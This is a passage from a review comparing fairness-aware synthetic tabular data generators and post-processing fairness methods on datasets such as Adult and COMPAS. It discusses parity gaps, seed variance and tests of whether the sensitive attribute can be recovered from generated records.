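| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 (0.826) | 0.687 (0.689) | 0.885 (0.609) | 0.702 (0.708) |

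The ranking depends heavily on the dataset, which the means don't show. On Adult, FairTGAN beat FairDiffuseVQVAE on both parity and AUC. On the other two datasets, FairTGAN gave worse parity than training on real data. FairDiffuseVQVAE had its best ratio on COMPAS, but with an AUC of 0.609, not far above chance. FairCB kept a high AUC on all three datasets, but according to the paper it largely memorises the training records.

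Ratios also vary greatly among generators with no fairness mechanism. On COMPAS they ranged from 0.436 for STaSy to 0.855 for CoDi, both diffusion models. If a comparison includes only one ordinary generator, readers could therefore mistake a difference caused by the generator's design for an effect of the fairness term.

FairDiffuseVQVAE's parity ratio also varied across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.142 on Adult, 0.236 on Bank Marketing and 0.114 on COMPAS. With so few runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the mean ratio includes the real-data ratio on every dataset. The paper also reports the better of two classifiers' scores separately for each measure and seed, so the parity ratio and the AUC may come from different classifiers.

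The paper's claimed improvements over FairTabDDPM of 47% in parity and 100% in equalized odds are unreliable for another reason. In the paper's results, all three of FairTabDDPM's equalized-odds ratios and two of its three parity ratios are identical to those of TabDDPM, the version without a fairness mechanism.

On the Utah income data, the gap varied less for TABFAIRGDT than for TabFairGAN, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.062 respectively. *TABFAIRGDT* reports that the generator's results varied much more between data splits than between repeated runs on the same split.

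Results for the same generator can also differ between studies. Four of the six tested TabFairGAN on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute.

| Study | Classifier | Performance | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | Neural network | Balanced accuracy 0.50 | 0.000 |
| Le Quy and colleagues | Decision tree | Balanced accuracy 0.70 | 0.027 |
| Li and colleagues | Neural network | Accuracy 81% | 0.042 |
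| *TABFAIRGDT* | LightGBM | AUC 0.830 | 0.043 |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | XGBoost | Accuracy 54% | 0.123 |

Rajabi and Garibay's own figure was 0.082. The studies used different classifiers, test records and settings, so the table can't show which of these affected the gap most. It does show that a single published gap is a poor predictor of the gap another user of the same generator will get.

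### Correcting the decisions instead

Angelozzi and Arcolezi produced differentially private tables with AIM and MST, neither of which is a fair generator, and then applied eight established fairness methods before, during or after a classifier's training. They tested twelve levels of privacy on Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and an artificial dataset with known biases.

With AIM, the fairness methods reduced the parity gap by 0.088 on average compared with training on the private table alone, and narrowed it in 74% of matched runs. The difference in true positive rates fell by 0.119, but the difference between the groups' accuracies rose by 0.020. Groups can have equal acceptance rates and still have very unequal accuracy, as the constant classifier illustrates.

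Methods that adjust a trained classifier's decisions gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. On a score combining the two, the better of two such methods beat the best method applied before training in 73% of comparisons and the best method applied during training in 79%. The average differences were small, at 0.020 and 0.029 on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 0. Their confidence intervals are narrow because they come from thousands of runs, but those runs used only four datasets, so the intervals are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other datasets.

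One of the eight methods, Learning Fair Representations, has an aim close to FairGAN's. It re-encodes the training records so that a person's group is harder to identify. This often brought the gaps close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS it sometimes left only one class in the training data, so no classifier could be trained.

Of the two most successful methods, one changes decisions near the acceptance threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group, and the other changes some decisions at random with probabilities that depend on the group. Both need to know each applicant's group, which a lender may not be allowed to use, and both need records for calibration. The main experiments calibrated on real records, which the privacy guarantee does not cover, but the ranking stayed the same when Angelozzi and Arcolezi used private records instead.

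### The missing test of attribute recovery

The six studies judge fairness by labels or by a classifier's predictions, usually for one label chosen in advance. None measures how well a new attacker can recover the sensitive attribute from whole generated records, although FairGAN was designed to prevent such recovery. Li and colleagues come closest, because they test a second label and measure how much the predictions reveal about the sensitive attribute.

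*Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* criticises this reliance on a classifier, naming TabFairGAN, DECAF and CuTS among the examples. It tests its own generator in two other ways. First, it measures the balanced error rate of classifiers that predict the sensitive attribute. Second, it divides the generated records into two clusters without using that attribute and compares how the groups are spread between them. If 60% of men and 40% of women fall into the first cluster, the score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means that cluster membership gives no information about sex.

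Testing how well the other features predict sex could reverse some of the rankings. TabFairGDT does well on parity, but its features predict sex about as well as the real ones do. A table from FairGAN might score worse on income and still make sex harder to predict.
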